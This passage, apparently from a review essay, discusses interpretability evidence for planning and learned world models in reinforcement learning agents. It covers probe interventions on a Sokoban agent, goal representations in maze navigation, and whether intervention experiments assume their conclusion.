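The experimenters then built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. To change this, they added the probe's weights for "never" at squares along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route:

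| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe weights | Agent's own route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes worked too, though for the agent's own route their success rates varied widely between sets. So in some cases, disturbing the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it. But the probe's weights worked much more often, especially in the third layer, so the activity they represent very likely guides the agent's behaviour.

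Both concepts describe what the agent is going to do, so they are not quite forecasts of what would happen if it did something else. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports more direct evidence of such forecasts in a Sokoban network that also learned without a built-in model. Some of the network's activations store future moves, and the connections between them are part of a learned world model, encoding how each action changes a position. The network uses these connections to plan, extending a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target. When a route meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and removes the last few steps, allowing another route to develop.

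Bush and colleagues' result shows that planning can arise without being built in. But the Sokoban agent's task is always to push the boxes onto the targets, and it has no goal input that could change how much that is worth, so the result doesn't show that a network that passes a devaluation test is planning. To look for a link between planning and passing the test, an experimenter could train a Sokoban agent that receives a reward weight for each target as input, then set one weight to zero and check whether the decoded routes to that target disappear before the agent moves.

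### How networks combine the goal with the situation

Most goal-conditioned networks simply join the goal and the state into one list of numbers and process them together. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how much such networks use the information in the goal input. In one task, a simulated walking robot had to reach places in a large maze. The experimenters described each goal in three ways:

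- Exact distances to the goal from 256 landmarks led to 30.0% success.
- A learned approximation of these distances led to 32.2% success.
- A fixed list of random numbers for each place led to 31.9% success.

These differences are well within the variation between training runs. The random numbers contain no information about where a goal is, so the agents apparently used the goal input as little more than a label. Adding the same kind of random code to the agent's *current* position raised success by about 40 percentage points, so the networks could benefit from a better description of their situation.

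A network can use a label only if it learned during training what to do with it. It could have learned a rule for each goal, or it could use the label to look up a place in a world model. The result fits both explanations, but it makes it unlikely that the network would succeed immediately with an entirely new label.

Sakib and colleagues also looked for a specific planning calculation. Given the distances between landmarks *aᵢ*, the state *s* and the goal *g*, a network could estimate the shortest route by finding the best landmark to pass through:

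distance(s, g) ≈ min over *i* of [d(aᵢ, s) + d(aᵢ, g)]

The network had an attention mechanism that could have selected this landmark, but the mechanism tended to select landmarks near the goal, wherever the agent was. Adding the mechanism still raised success by about 23 points, so it helped the agent without performing the calculation.

A network's design can also rule out some kinds of learned prediction. In *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026), the input marks one of eight goals and one of 25 positions. Fixed connections mix the two, and training changes only the weights that turn the resulting activity into action values. A new goal can change the agent's choice at once, but the fixed connections cannot hold a learned world model because training never changes them. A probe that read the goal or the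 position from this network would only recover its input.

*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* describes a network much closer to what goal-directed control requires. Its input specifies the reward at each place and future time. Separate groups of units represent where the agent will be at each future step, and the connections between the groups reflect how the environment works. Changing the reward input can therefore change the route without changing the connections. Ordinary recurrent networks trained on the task developed a similar structure.

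One reviewer objected that the reward input may already contain most of the plan, because it specifies where and when the agent should be. This objection is weaker if rewards vary so much that the agent can't get from the best place at one moment to the best place at the next, because the network must then still find a connected route. Another reviewer asked whether any network trained on a task of fixed length would develop units that track future time, even without planning. Comparing the network with one trained on equally long tasks that require no choice of route would help answer this.

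### Does an intervention assume a world model?

Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. A researcher changes what seems to be the agent's representation of the world, then checks whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues argue that requiring the agent to adapt in this way amounts to assuming that it performs well when something interferes with its environment. But according to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, an agent that performs well under enough such changes must already have a causal model, so the researcher would be assuming the conclusion.

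The experiments are not circular in this sense, because the agent can fail to respond as predicted. Arghal and colleagues' single-layer patches had no effect, and Bush and colleagues' interventions on the box's route failed almost half the time in the first layer. The objection is stronger when a researcher treats adaptation as the definition of having a world model, because that would wrongly exclude an agent that could have an accurate model and still behave badly when someone tampers with it.

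Success can also be ambiguous, because the researcher chooses what to call the altered activity. Activity labelled "a box will move right from here" might instead mean "push right here". Richens and colleagues raise a related problem with probes trained on labelled examples. The world model may be in the agent, in the probe or partly in both. Extracting the model from the policy alone avoids this problem, but it can't show which activity produces a choice.

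Changing the goal during an intervention would help to show whether the altered activity encodes a forecast or a command. In the two-lever box, exchanging the forecasts should make the agent switch to the right lever when A is valuable and to the left lever when A is worthless. If the activity instead encoded the command "press right", the same change would push the agent towards the right lever under both goals. Bush and colleagues could not make this comparison because their agent's goal never changed. Arghal and colleagues varied their agent's goal, but they patched the agent's position or the goal's position, not a forecast of what each move would bring.
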